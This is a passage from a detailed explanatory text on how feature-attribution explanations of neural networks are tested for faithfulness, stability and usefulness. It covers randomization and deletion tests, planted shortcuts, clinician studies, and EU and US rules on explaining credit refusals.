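An explanation of a trained network should depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) test this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replace the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redraw the saliency map each time. Second, they train another network on the same images with shuffled labels. This network can only memorise, so it gets over 95% of its training images right but does no better than chance on new ones. If it produces the same map as the network trained on the true labels, the map cannot show how images relate to labels. For example, if a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same map as one trained on the real diagnoses, the map would reveal nothing about the disease.

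Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized. Guided back-propagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by a guided back-propagation map, also failed. The maps from both failing methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a network.

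In the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, a bird's shape was still visible after several groups of layers were randomized, and the ranking of the scores by size changed little. But the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The shape survives because both methods multiply by the input. For example, the black background of a white digit scores 0 whatever the weights are, so the digit appears in the map of any network.

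In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the results depend on the task. A digit image contains nothing but the digit, so a random network may respond to it too, and similar maps for the trained and random networks could both be right. They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit image, and trained one network to recognise the addition and another to recognise the digit. In another, each picture paired an object such as an espresso with one such as a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso's group.

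Guided back-propagation passed the test on these tasks. Its maps for the trained networks highlighted the relevant object, and its maps for the random networks were clearly different. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against, but they knew which object should stand out. Their result shows that failing on ordinary images is not enough to rule a method out, but it does not show that guided back-propagation is faithful. For the network f₁, guided back-propagation gives x₂ a score of zero even where x₂ lowers the output.

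Yona and Greenfeld also suspect that the test, when done carefully, is too easy to pass. A map only has to depend on the weights, whether or not it does so in the right way. A method that reversed the order of the scores in each gradient map would pass as easily as the gradient.

### Deleting the features that score highest

If an explanation ranks features correctly, removing the highest-ranked ones should change the output most. In a deletion test, a program removes features one at a time, starting with the highest score, and records the output after each removal. The average of these outputs is roughly the area under their curve, and a low area suggests that the explanation is faithful. An insertion test starts from the baseline and restores features in the same order, so a high area suggests faithfulness.

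With (0, 0) as the baseline, the loan model gives these outputs as the program deletes its two inputs:

| Applicant | Income deleted first | Savings deleted first |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.3, 0.2, 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

For the applicant at (0.1, 0.1), the output falls faster when income is removed first, so explanations that rank income higher score better on the test. This is reasonable, since income contributes more. For the applicant at (1, 1), either input alone is enough for approval, so the outputs are 1, 1 and 0 whichever input is removed first. An insertion test gives 0, 1 and 1 in either order, so neither test can rank the two inputs. Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and a method that attributed everything to savings would all get the same area here.

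Even where the order matters, the test ignores the size of the scores. In *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the example of two explanations with scores of (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1.1, 100). Both get the same result because they lead to the same deletions in the same order, although one feature far outweighs the others only in the second.

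Deleting pixels also produces images unlike those the network was trained on, so the output may change because of the gaps rather than because the deleted pixels were important.

### Training a new network on what is left

One solution is to train a new network on images with pixels removed, a test that *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls Remove and Retrain, or ROAR. In every training and test image, a program replaces the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 30%, with a constant value. It then trains a network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A large fall in accuracy is good evidence that the explanation found informative pixels. The researchers repeat the training five times for each explanation method and each share of pixels replaced.

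Several popular methods do badly on this test. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When Integrated Gradients, Deep SHAP or guided back-propagation chose which pixels to remove, accuracy did not fall until 70% of them were gone. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that Integrated Gradients did poorly, despite satisfying axioms such as completeness.

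Grad-CAM did much better in both studies, but this may be partly because its maps are smooth. Smoothing the maps from the 2021 study's own method improved that method's result to about Grad-CAM's level. A smooth map removes whole patches, while a grainy one removes scattered pixels, whose values a new network can probably infer from their neighbours.

ROAR also tests a different network from the one being explained, as its creators acknowledge. If accuracy does not fall, another feature may carry the same information. Suppose every loan applicant has either full income and full savings or neither. A new network trained without the income column could decide every case correctly from savings, even though the original network used income. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that ROAR measures which features matter for a model's accuracy, not for a particular prediction,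 so its values are not comparable with deletion and insertion scores.

A retrained network can even learn from which pixels were removed. Li and colleagues altered 70% of the pixels in every CIFAR-10 image in two ways. One covered a circle in the centre, where the object usually is. The other covered the centre and a small region at the edge whose position depended on the image's class. The retrained networks scored 66% on the first version and 88% on the second, because the position of the extra region revealed the class. An attribution method could reveal the class in the same way if the pixels it picks out for ships form a different shape from those it picks out for frogs. ROAR would then underrate a good explanation, because the network's accuracy would stay high after those pixels were removed.

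### Choosing what fills the hole

Another approach is to keep the original network and find a better replacement for the deleted features. *AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, May 2026) takes the replacements from an adversarial version of the same input, made by changing its values slightly to increase the network's error. The changes are just large enough that replacing every feature reduces accuracy to about chance. The paper compares this method, called adversarial information masking, with two common alternatives, zeros and values interpolated from neighbouring features, on images, sounds and recordings of brain activity.

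The choice of replacement affected which explanation method ranked as most faithful. For each of six types of input, the method that ranked first with adversarial values was different from the ones that ranked first with zeros and with interpolation. For sound spectrograms, the two methods that ranked first with zeros and with interpolation were among the least faithful with adversarial values. A ranking of explanation methods from a deletion test may therefore depend as much on the replacement as on the explanations.

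Hsieh and colleagues used random scores to check the replacements. With random scores, accuracy should fall equally fast whether the program replaces the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring features first, so any average gap comes from the replacement. The adversarial values generally gave the smallest gap. In 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, network and feature type, they also gave the most consistent ranking of explanation methods between the two orders. Hsieh and colleagues caution that a consistent ranking may still be wrong, since interpolation can produce one by leaving useful information in the input.

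This improves on zeros, but an adversarial value does not represent an absent feature, because it is the original value changed in a direction that worsens the network's answer. The test therefore measures which features can most easily worsen that answer when changed.

Area scores are also hard to compare between networks. Suppose deleting all the features reduces one network's accuracy from 90% to 10% and another's from 60% to 10%. Halfway through the deletions, their accuracies are 50% and 35%. The lower accuracy makes the weaker network's explanation look better, although both networks have gone through half of their total fall. Hsieh and colleagues correct for this by dividing each fall by the total fall, but their correction does not account for some networks being more sensitive to altered inputs than others.

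### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing explanations on a network when they already know which features matter to it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) altered a dataset so that a network had to rely on features they had planted in it. A faithful explanation should highlight those features. They tested saliency maps, attention weights and rationales, which are excerpts that a model selects from a text and bases its answer on. They found several deficiencies and recommended that new methods pass such a test before deployment.

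The results of tests with planted features depend on which features the researchers plant. Li and colleagues showed this with two dummy methods and two altered versions of CIFAR-100. In one version, a small square containing a number indicated each image's class, and in the other, a pattern of horizontal stripes did. One dummy method favoured square patches and the other averaged importance across each band of the image. Each did very well on the dataset it was designed for and badly on the other. The method that favoured squares also beat Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP in a deletion test on the dataset with squares, but came last on the unaltered photographs. A method's success on planted features is therefore weak evidence of how well it works on natural ones.

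A network may also ignore some of the planted features. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so an explanation that highlighted both would have seemed correct even though the network ignored the central objects. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights of their test networks by hand instead of training them.

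Their main network has 17 layers and finds which of several colours covers the most pixels in an image. It is built from small circuits that recognise a single whole number. Let

Aᵢ(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

For whole numbers, Aᵢ(x) is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. The circuit ReLU(A₄(x) − A₅(x)) outputs 1 when x is 5 and 0 for every other whole number. To recognise a colour, the network adds the outputs of three such circuits, one each for red, green and blue, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU. The result is 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels. Every pixel in a coloured patch matters equally, and the background has no effect.

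Zhang and colleagues score each map by its precision, the share of its total importance that falls on relevant pixels, and its recall, the share of the relevant pixels' importance that it captures. They combine the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a method needs 0.5 to pass. For example, a map with precision 0.4 and recall 0.9 scores 0.55.

Whether a method passed often depended on its settings:

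- **Integrated Gradients and occlusion** passed when the baseline was the true background, a very dark grey with a value of 20 out of 255 for each colour. They failed when the baseline was black, which is a common default.
- **LIME** passed or failed depending on which program divided the image into patches.
- **Deep SHAP** found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. It passed only when Zhang and colleagues ignored the signs.
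- **Grad-CAM** passed for pixels that counted towards the answer, after Zhang and colleagues had blurred the correct map to allow for its coarseness.

The baseline result is particularly worrying for anyone who uses Integrated Gradients on photographs, because few people could tell the two baselines apart by eye and a real photograph has no true baseline.

Zhang and colleagues also used their network to check the deletion and insertion tests. They ranked the explanation methods by each test and compared the ranking with the one based on the known answer. They did this for a version of the network that ignores unfamiliar colours and for another that reacts to them unpredictably, as trained networks often do. They included Sensitivity-N, which checks whether the scores of the removed pixels add up to an amount that tracks the change in output. A correlation of 1 would mean that a test ranked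 the methods perfectly:

| Test | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network reacts to unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

This is some of the best evidence about these tests, because the correct ranking is known. Unfamiliar inputs made the insertion test almost worthless. Even without them, insertion and deletion agreed only moderately with the correct ranking. Sensitivity-N did best both with and without unfamiliar inputs, perhaps because it uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

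It is uncertain how far these results apply to trained networks. Zhang and colleagues accept that their network does not fully resemble a trained one, and they did not test transformers, the type of network behind language models. A trained network is unlikely to contain circuits that respond to exactly one brightness value, and a method might fail on such circuits but still do well on smoother ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore present the test as a way to find methods and settings that cannot be trusted everywhere, and say that passing it does not show that a method is faithful in general.

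### Checking the network's internal activity

Deletion and insertion tests measure only the output, so an explanation can score well even if the network reaches that output by a different route on the altered input. Zhang and Mcmillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, demonstrated this by searching directly for the map with the highest insertion score. On ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, the resulting maps scored 0.849, compared with 0.563 for Grad-CAM, but they looked like noise. The same search still produced a map for 93–98% of completely black images, which contain nothing to find.

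They found that these maps disrupted the network's internal activations, and then repeated the search while blocking changes that would push neurons away from their activations on the original image. In the image network VGG16, this reduced the disruption in the last feature layer to less than a sixth. Three of the four versions of this restriction almost never produced a map for a black image. The fourth, which only stopped active neurons from weakening, still produced one for about 95% of black images in two of the four networks. Keeping the original neurons active was therefore not enough, because others could switch on and take over, as happened in the four-neuron network when someone removed b.

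The experiment is strong evidence that a high insertion score does not make an explanation faithful, but weaker evidence that similar activations make it faithful. Zhang and Mcmillan call activation similarity a proxy, and they designed their restricted search to do well on it. Removing part of an image also changes some activations even when the explanation is right, and nobody knows how much change should count against an explanation.

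Researchers can also intervene on the network's internal parts. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 small in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few units from a large set, and trained a small classifier on those units to tell positive from negative film reviews. They scored each unit's importance to the classifier with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, then changed the units one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

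When the classifier was a small neural network, the three methods agreed fairly well with one another, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. But their scores correlated only weakly with the size of the effects in GPT-2 (at most 0.28), and almost not at all with the direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence of faithfulness.

Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because the scores explain the classifier while the interventions test GPT-2. When Xie and Al-Moubayed used a linear classifier instead, the three methods were mathematically identical and exactly right about the classifier, but the correlation between the scores and the size of the effects was only 0.26. The classifier probably relies on different units from the ones GPT-2 uses to choose its next word. The result is a good reason not to treat an explanation of a classifier attached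 to a model as an explanation of the model, but we can learn little from it about whether SHAP describes the classifier correctly.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also ran a test with a partly known answer. They added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, or deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, and checked whether SHAP gave higher scores to the units whose activations had changed. Given one changed and one unchanged unit, SHAP ranked the changed one higher 79% of the time after an addition but only 52% after a deletion, where chance is 50%. They suggest that a deletion changes many units by small amounts that are hard to detect. They studied only one small model, one layer and one task.

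### When the input barely changes

Many researchers also want explanations to be stable, so that nearly identical inputs get nearly identical explanations. Stability conflicts with faithfulness when the network's behaviour changes abruptly between such inputs. For loan applicants at (0.33, 0.33) and (0.34, 0.34), the model's outputs are 0.99 and 1, but the gradient is (2, 1) for the first and (0, 0) for the second, and both gradients are correct. Stability also doesn't make an explanation informative, since a method that always highlighted the centre of a photograph would be perfectly stable.

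The comparison makes even less sense if the prediction changes, since an explanation of "dog" should differ from an explanation of "cat". In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (April 2026), Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar therefore compared explanations only when the network predicted the same class before and after the image was changed. They rotated, shifted, brightened and compressed about 70,000 images, and added noise to them. On CIFAR-10 and COCO, a set of everyday scenes, fewer than 1% of the images kept their predicted class after shifting, brightening or compression. A stability test that included the other images would mostly have measured changes in the prediction.

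These figures exaggerate the problem for ordinary use, because the networks had been trained on ImageNet and not on the other two datasets, and the tiny CIFAR-10 images had been enlarged sevenfold. On ImageNet, an average of 63.3% of the images kept their class. More than a third still changed class, so a stability test should always report how many pairs it left out.

Among the remaining pairs, Grad-CAM was the most stable method on every dataset. On ImageNet it scored 0.72 out of 1, compared with 0.46 for Integrated Gradients and 0.33 for LIME. Grad-CAM scored higher partly because its maps are so coarse that small movements may not show up. The test also compares the maps without realigning them, so if rotating a photograph moves a dog's head, a map that correctly follows the head loses points. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar state that a method can be stable and still highlight irrelevant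 features.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, count two inputs as similar only if they are close and the network gives the predicted class nearly the same logit for both, which is stricter than requiring the same predicted class. Visual similarity is a poor guide to whether the logits match. In one example, faint random noise made the network misclassify about half of the altered copies of an image, and slightly stronger noise raised the share to 85%. They therefore train a generative network to produce suitable variants of each image.

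Their condition separates unstable explanations from unstable predictions better than earlier tests did. The gradient in the loan example would still fail it, because the explanation changes completely while the outputs, 0.99 and 1, are almost equal. Instability is a practical problem for someone who has to act on an explanation, but it does not prove the explanation wrong. People can also deliberately make explanations misleading, so even a convincing, stable explanation may have been tampered with.

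### Rejecting a method and supporting an explanation

A randomization test can rule out a map but cannot confirm that it is faithful. If the map ignores the weights on a task where they should matter, it cannot explain what the network learned, but a map that responds to the weights may still be wrong. A network with hand-set weights can also refute the claim that a method is faithful for every network, since one failure is enough. A stability test compares a method's explanations for two similar inputs, so it can show that the method is unfaithful only if there is separate evidence that the network treats those inputs in the same way.

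Known-answer tests can also support a method, for networks and data similar to those in the test. Yona and Greenfeld suggest designing tasks to find out which method works best for a given purpose, rather than trying to rule methods out altogether. Clark and colleagues ran a test of this kind using watermarks on images of cats and dogs, and the methods they tried did poorly.

Intervening on the network can support a particular explanation if the explanation makes a claim that the intervention can test. For example, running the loan model on (0, 1) confirms the claim "This applicant's savings were enough for approval". The support is stronger if the explanation predicts a specific new output, as when replacing the Texas units with California ones made Claude answer "Sacramento". A deletion score gives much weaker support because it averages over many altered inputs and mixes the effect of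 the features with the effect of whatever replaced them.

A Shapley value of 1/2 does not specify the model's output for any single altered input. A program can check that it calculated the value accurately, but anyone who takes the value to mean that the applicant needed her savings has to test that separately. Running the model on (1, 0) shows that she did not need them.

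## Do these explanations help the people who use them?

An engineer may use an explanation to find faults in a network, a doctor to decide whether to follow its advice, and a loan applicant to contest its decision. An explanation that helps one of these people may not help another. A heatmap that highlights a hospital's name in the corner of an X-ray would give an engineer a good reason to retrain the network, but it would not help a doctor tell whether the patient has pneumonia. A list of the inputs that counted most against a loan applicant may satisfy the law without showing her what to change.

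### Shortcuts that explanations revealed

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but could not answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that researchers now use his name for models that get their answers from unintended cues, or shortcuts.

The best-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that is not a neural network. Both were trained on a standard set of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses well. Layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network, but for the older classifier it highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse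 photographs had a tag naming their source.

A highlighted tag is weak evidence by itself, as Clark and colleagues' watermarked cats and dogs showed. But Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" answer but barely affected the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These tests confirmed what the researchers had suspected from the heatmap, that the older classifier relied on the tag.

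The deep network also had a shortcut, which the researchers missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. They found it with a program that groups similar heatmaps. In one group of aeroplane pictures, the heatmaps highlighted the borders. The network accepts only square images, so the software pads the edges of the others, and around aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

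Explanations also exposed a more dangerous fault early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups had reported networks that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that such networks relied on shortcuts, features unrelated to the disease such as text markers on the image and the patient's position, and failed in new hospitals. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* reports that they combined explanation techniques with generative networks, which can produce altered versions of an X-ray. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that good results on data from elsewhere do not rule out shortcuts.

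### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

In these cases, experts were investigating models closely, but an engineer checking a model before a hospital uses it may not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues recreated this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) by planting shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They put the tag, for instance, on every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as faulty if adding the shortcut to other images produced the answer linked to it more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

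When an X-ray had the tag, saliency maps for the faulty networks usually highlighted it. On hand X-rays, the maps' similarity to an ideal map of the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the maps for sound networks often highlighted the tag too, with similarities between 0.46 and 0.61. On X-rays without the tag, the maps for faulty and sound networks differed, but nothing in them indicated a tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

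Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned some participants about possible shortcuts and did not warn the others. The table gives the median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
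|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. Concept scores measure how much an output depends on something the user has named, such as a tag, so somebody has to suspect the tag first. The heatmaps helped somewhat even without a warning, lowering the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3. But 3 means undecided, and an undecided engineer may still approve the model.

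*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that these measures of similarity are hard to interpret. It compares how well explanations distinguish faulty networks from sound ones. It finds that explanations often contain much information about an unknown shortcut, but in forms people usually cannot see. The aeroplane padding fits this finding, because a program found the padding in the heatmaps after people had missed it.

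Explanations therefore reveal a shortcut best when it is visible, confined to one part of the image, and present in the images that someone inspects. The horse tag met all three conditions. A blur or a difference in contrast covers too much of the image for a heatmap to isolate it. For such cases, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each respond to one named property. If a classifier that responds only to sharpness can tell infected patients' X-rays from the rest, sharpness is a shortcut that a network could learn from those images. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset, but found neither in three datasets compiled by medical professionals. It can check only for properties that someone thought to include.

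### Deciding with a model's advice

A doctor who uses a network needs to know when to overrule it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail, using written case histories with chest X-rays. The clinicians first worked without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from deliberately biased ones, and a randomly chosen half also saw heatmaps. One biased model, for instance, diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

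| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Biased predictions lowered users' accuracy by 11 points. Heatmaps recovered only about two of those points, and the difference was not statistically significant. The biased models' heatmaps could highlight irrelevant areas such as bone, so evidence of a fault was often visible, but even a faithful explanation can fail to help a busy person notice the problem.

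The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had SmoothGrad heatmaps. Nearly all the improvement came from the prediction, and the further gain from the heatmaps was not statistically significant.

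Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found similar results in a wider meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, and explanations made no significant difference. The average covers many kinds of task and explanation, so some explanations may still help.

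Written reasoning may help the people who use it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 physicians diagnosed radiology cases after being randomly assigned to four groups. One group had no AI help, one saw a language model's diagnosis, one saw a differential diagnosis comparing several possibilities, and one saw the model's step-by-step reasoning. The physicians who saw the reasoning were about 12 percentage points more accurate than those without help and about 7 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis.

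This does not show that the reasoning was faithful, since a model can misdescribe its own computation, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with addition. But a physician can check a statement about a shadow on the lung against the scan, so the reasoning can help as a medical argument even if it doesn't accurately describe what the network computed.

In the same experiment, the differential diagnosis did about 10 points worse than the step-by-step reasoning. It was the closest of the formats to a contrastive explanation, but it compared the model's answer with several alternatives, not with the one a particular physician had in mind. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, describe a system that predicts what a person would probably choose and explains how the AI's choice differs from that.

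In an experiment with 628 people, Buçinca and colleagues compared these contrastive explanations with ordinary ones that only justify the AI's choice. The contrastive explanations significantly improved people's ability to make decisions without the AI, without reducing the accuracy of decisions they made with it. The best evidence here for contrastive explanations is therefore that they help people learn. A hospital that wants its doctors to keep their skills has a reason to care about this benefit even if diagnoses made with the AI are no better.

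### Contesting a decision in Europe

The most important European ruling on explanations came from a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused a customer the contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, had automatically rated the customer's credit as insufficient. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and an Austrian court asked the EU's Court of Justice what that phrase meant in practice.

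The Court of Justice of the European Union answered in February 2025, in Case C-203/22. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

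The Court's suggestion is very close to a counterfactual explanation. The applicant at (0, 0) could learn that the loan model used her income and savings, and that an income of 0.25 would have got her the loan. But a counterfactual does not have to mention every input, so the lender would need to list the inputs separately.

Feature importance can help with that list if the method gives zero to inputs the model ignores. Interventional Shapley values do this, but conditional ones can assign importance to savings even if the model never used them, which would misstate the procedure applied. A decision path could show how the model used the data if the path is short. A list of three rules would be short enough, but the path through an exact tree for a large network would fail for the same reason as the bare algorithm.

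Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. It applies when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers the effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right can cover decisions that an employee makes with AI advice.

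As of December 2026, it is unsettled whether an applicant refused credit can already use the right. In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the Act's regime for high-risk systems. The provisions it did not postpone have applied since 2 August 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 86 is one of them, based on the wording in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027.

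Article 86 may not cover older systems until later, if at all. Under the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which have a 2030 deadline. A bank could therefore keep an old credit model outside Article 86 by not changing its design. The GDPR has no such exemption. The European Commission has proposed changing the GDPR too, but the changes were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

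None of the three techniques can fully meet Article 86. Feature importance or a counterfactual could supply the main elements of a decision that follows directly from a score. But the role of the AI system depends on how the bank's employees used the score, including whether anyone could overrule it, and no analysis of the network can show that.

### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

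American lenders have had to explain refusals for much longer. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains that two federal laws require notices when a lender refuses credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must give specific principal reasons. The regulation's official interpretation requires these to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, repeated the requirement in a circular.

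The regulator withdrew that circular in May 2025, along with another about credit decisions based on complex algorithms. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes such guidance as non-binding and its withdrawal as "not necessarily final". Withdrawing the circulars doesn't repeal the regulation or its official interpretation. Amendments to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026, but none of the changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the notice of reasons. As of December 2026, lenders must still give that notice, even when they use a black box.

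The notice can still be quite uninformative. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that the regulation does not let a lender say only that the applicant's score was too low. But under the official interpretation, the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against her. For example, the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that it was too short.

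Feature importance suits this duty best, because it ranks the factors that lowered a score. The lender still has to choose a baseline. The CFPB's official interpretation of Regulation B describes two comparisons that lenders can use with a credit-scoring system: the average for applicants who only just passed, or the average for all applicants. Suppose those who just pass the loan model have an average income of 0.125 and average savings of 0.25, while all applicants average 0.5 on both. For the refused applicant at (0, 0), Integrated Gradients then gives:

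| Baseline | Score for income | Score for savings |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who just passed | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| All applicants | −0.67 | −0.33 |

Income and savings are equally important reasons in the first comparison, and income is twice as important as savings in the second. With only two inputs, the lender can list both. With 50 inputs, the choice of comparison could determine which reasons the applicant sees, since the interpretation discourages lenders from giving more than four.

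A counterfactual fits the American duty to give reasons less well. The smallest change that would get this applicant approved is to her income alone, so the counterfactual omits her savings, which are also a principal reason for the refusal. It would, however, give her an income to aim for, which the notice does not have to do. A decision path works if the lender uses a short rule list, because the rule that led to her refusal is the reason for it. This is one practical advantage of the interpretable models that Rudin recommends.

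### Trust without better decisions

Many studies of explanations measure whether people like or trust them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM highly for understandability and trust. In another study it covers, 118 people without medical expertise preferred counterfactual images to LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation, rating them higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction. These ratings are a good guide to how plausible people find the explanations, but not to how faithfully the explanations reflect the model's computation.

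*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explained advice, but the researchers showed participants only cases where the advice was correct. In such a test, anything that makes people follow the advice more often will make their decisions more accurate, even an explanation unrelated to the model.

When an AI's advice is sometimes wrong, the extra trust that explanations create can fail to improve people's decisions. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), on tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, and did not improve the joint accuracy of people and the AI.

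Suppose a doctor and a network are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated. If explanations raise the share of the network's advice she accepts from 70% to 90%, equally for good and bad advice, her accuracy stays at 80%. If the network is biased and right only half the time, the same increase lowers her accuracy from 59% to 53%. In both cases, explanations improve her decisions only if they make her reject bad advice more often than good advice.

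*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* suggests that it is hard for explanations to help the people who use them. Intensive-care physicians treated six simulated sepsis patients while an AI gave them safe or unsafe advice with explanations. They looked more at the advice when it was unsafe, but no more at the explanations. How much they looked at the explanations was also unrelated to how useful they said the explanations were.

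A refused loan applicant is in a weaker position than these physicians, because she usually cannot compare the explanation with other evidence. Suppose a bank's model uses only income, but the bank explains her refusal with conditional Shapley values, which attribute it partly to her savings. "Insufficient savings" is a believable reason, so she could spend two years building up her savings, apply again on the same income, and be refused again.
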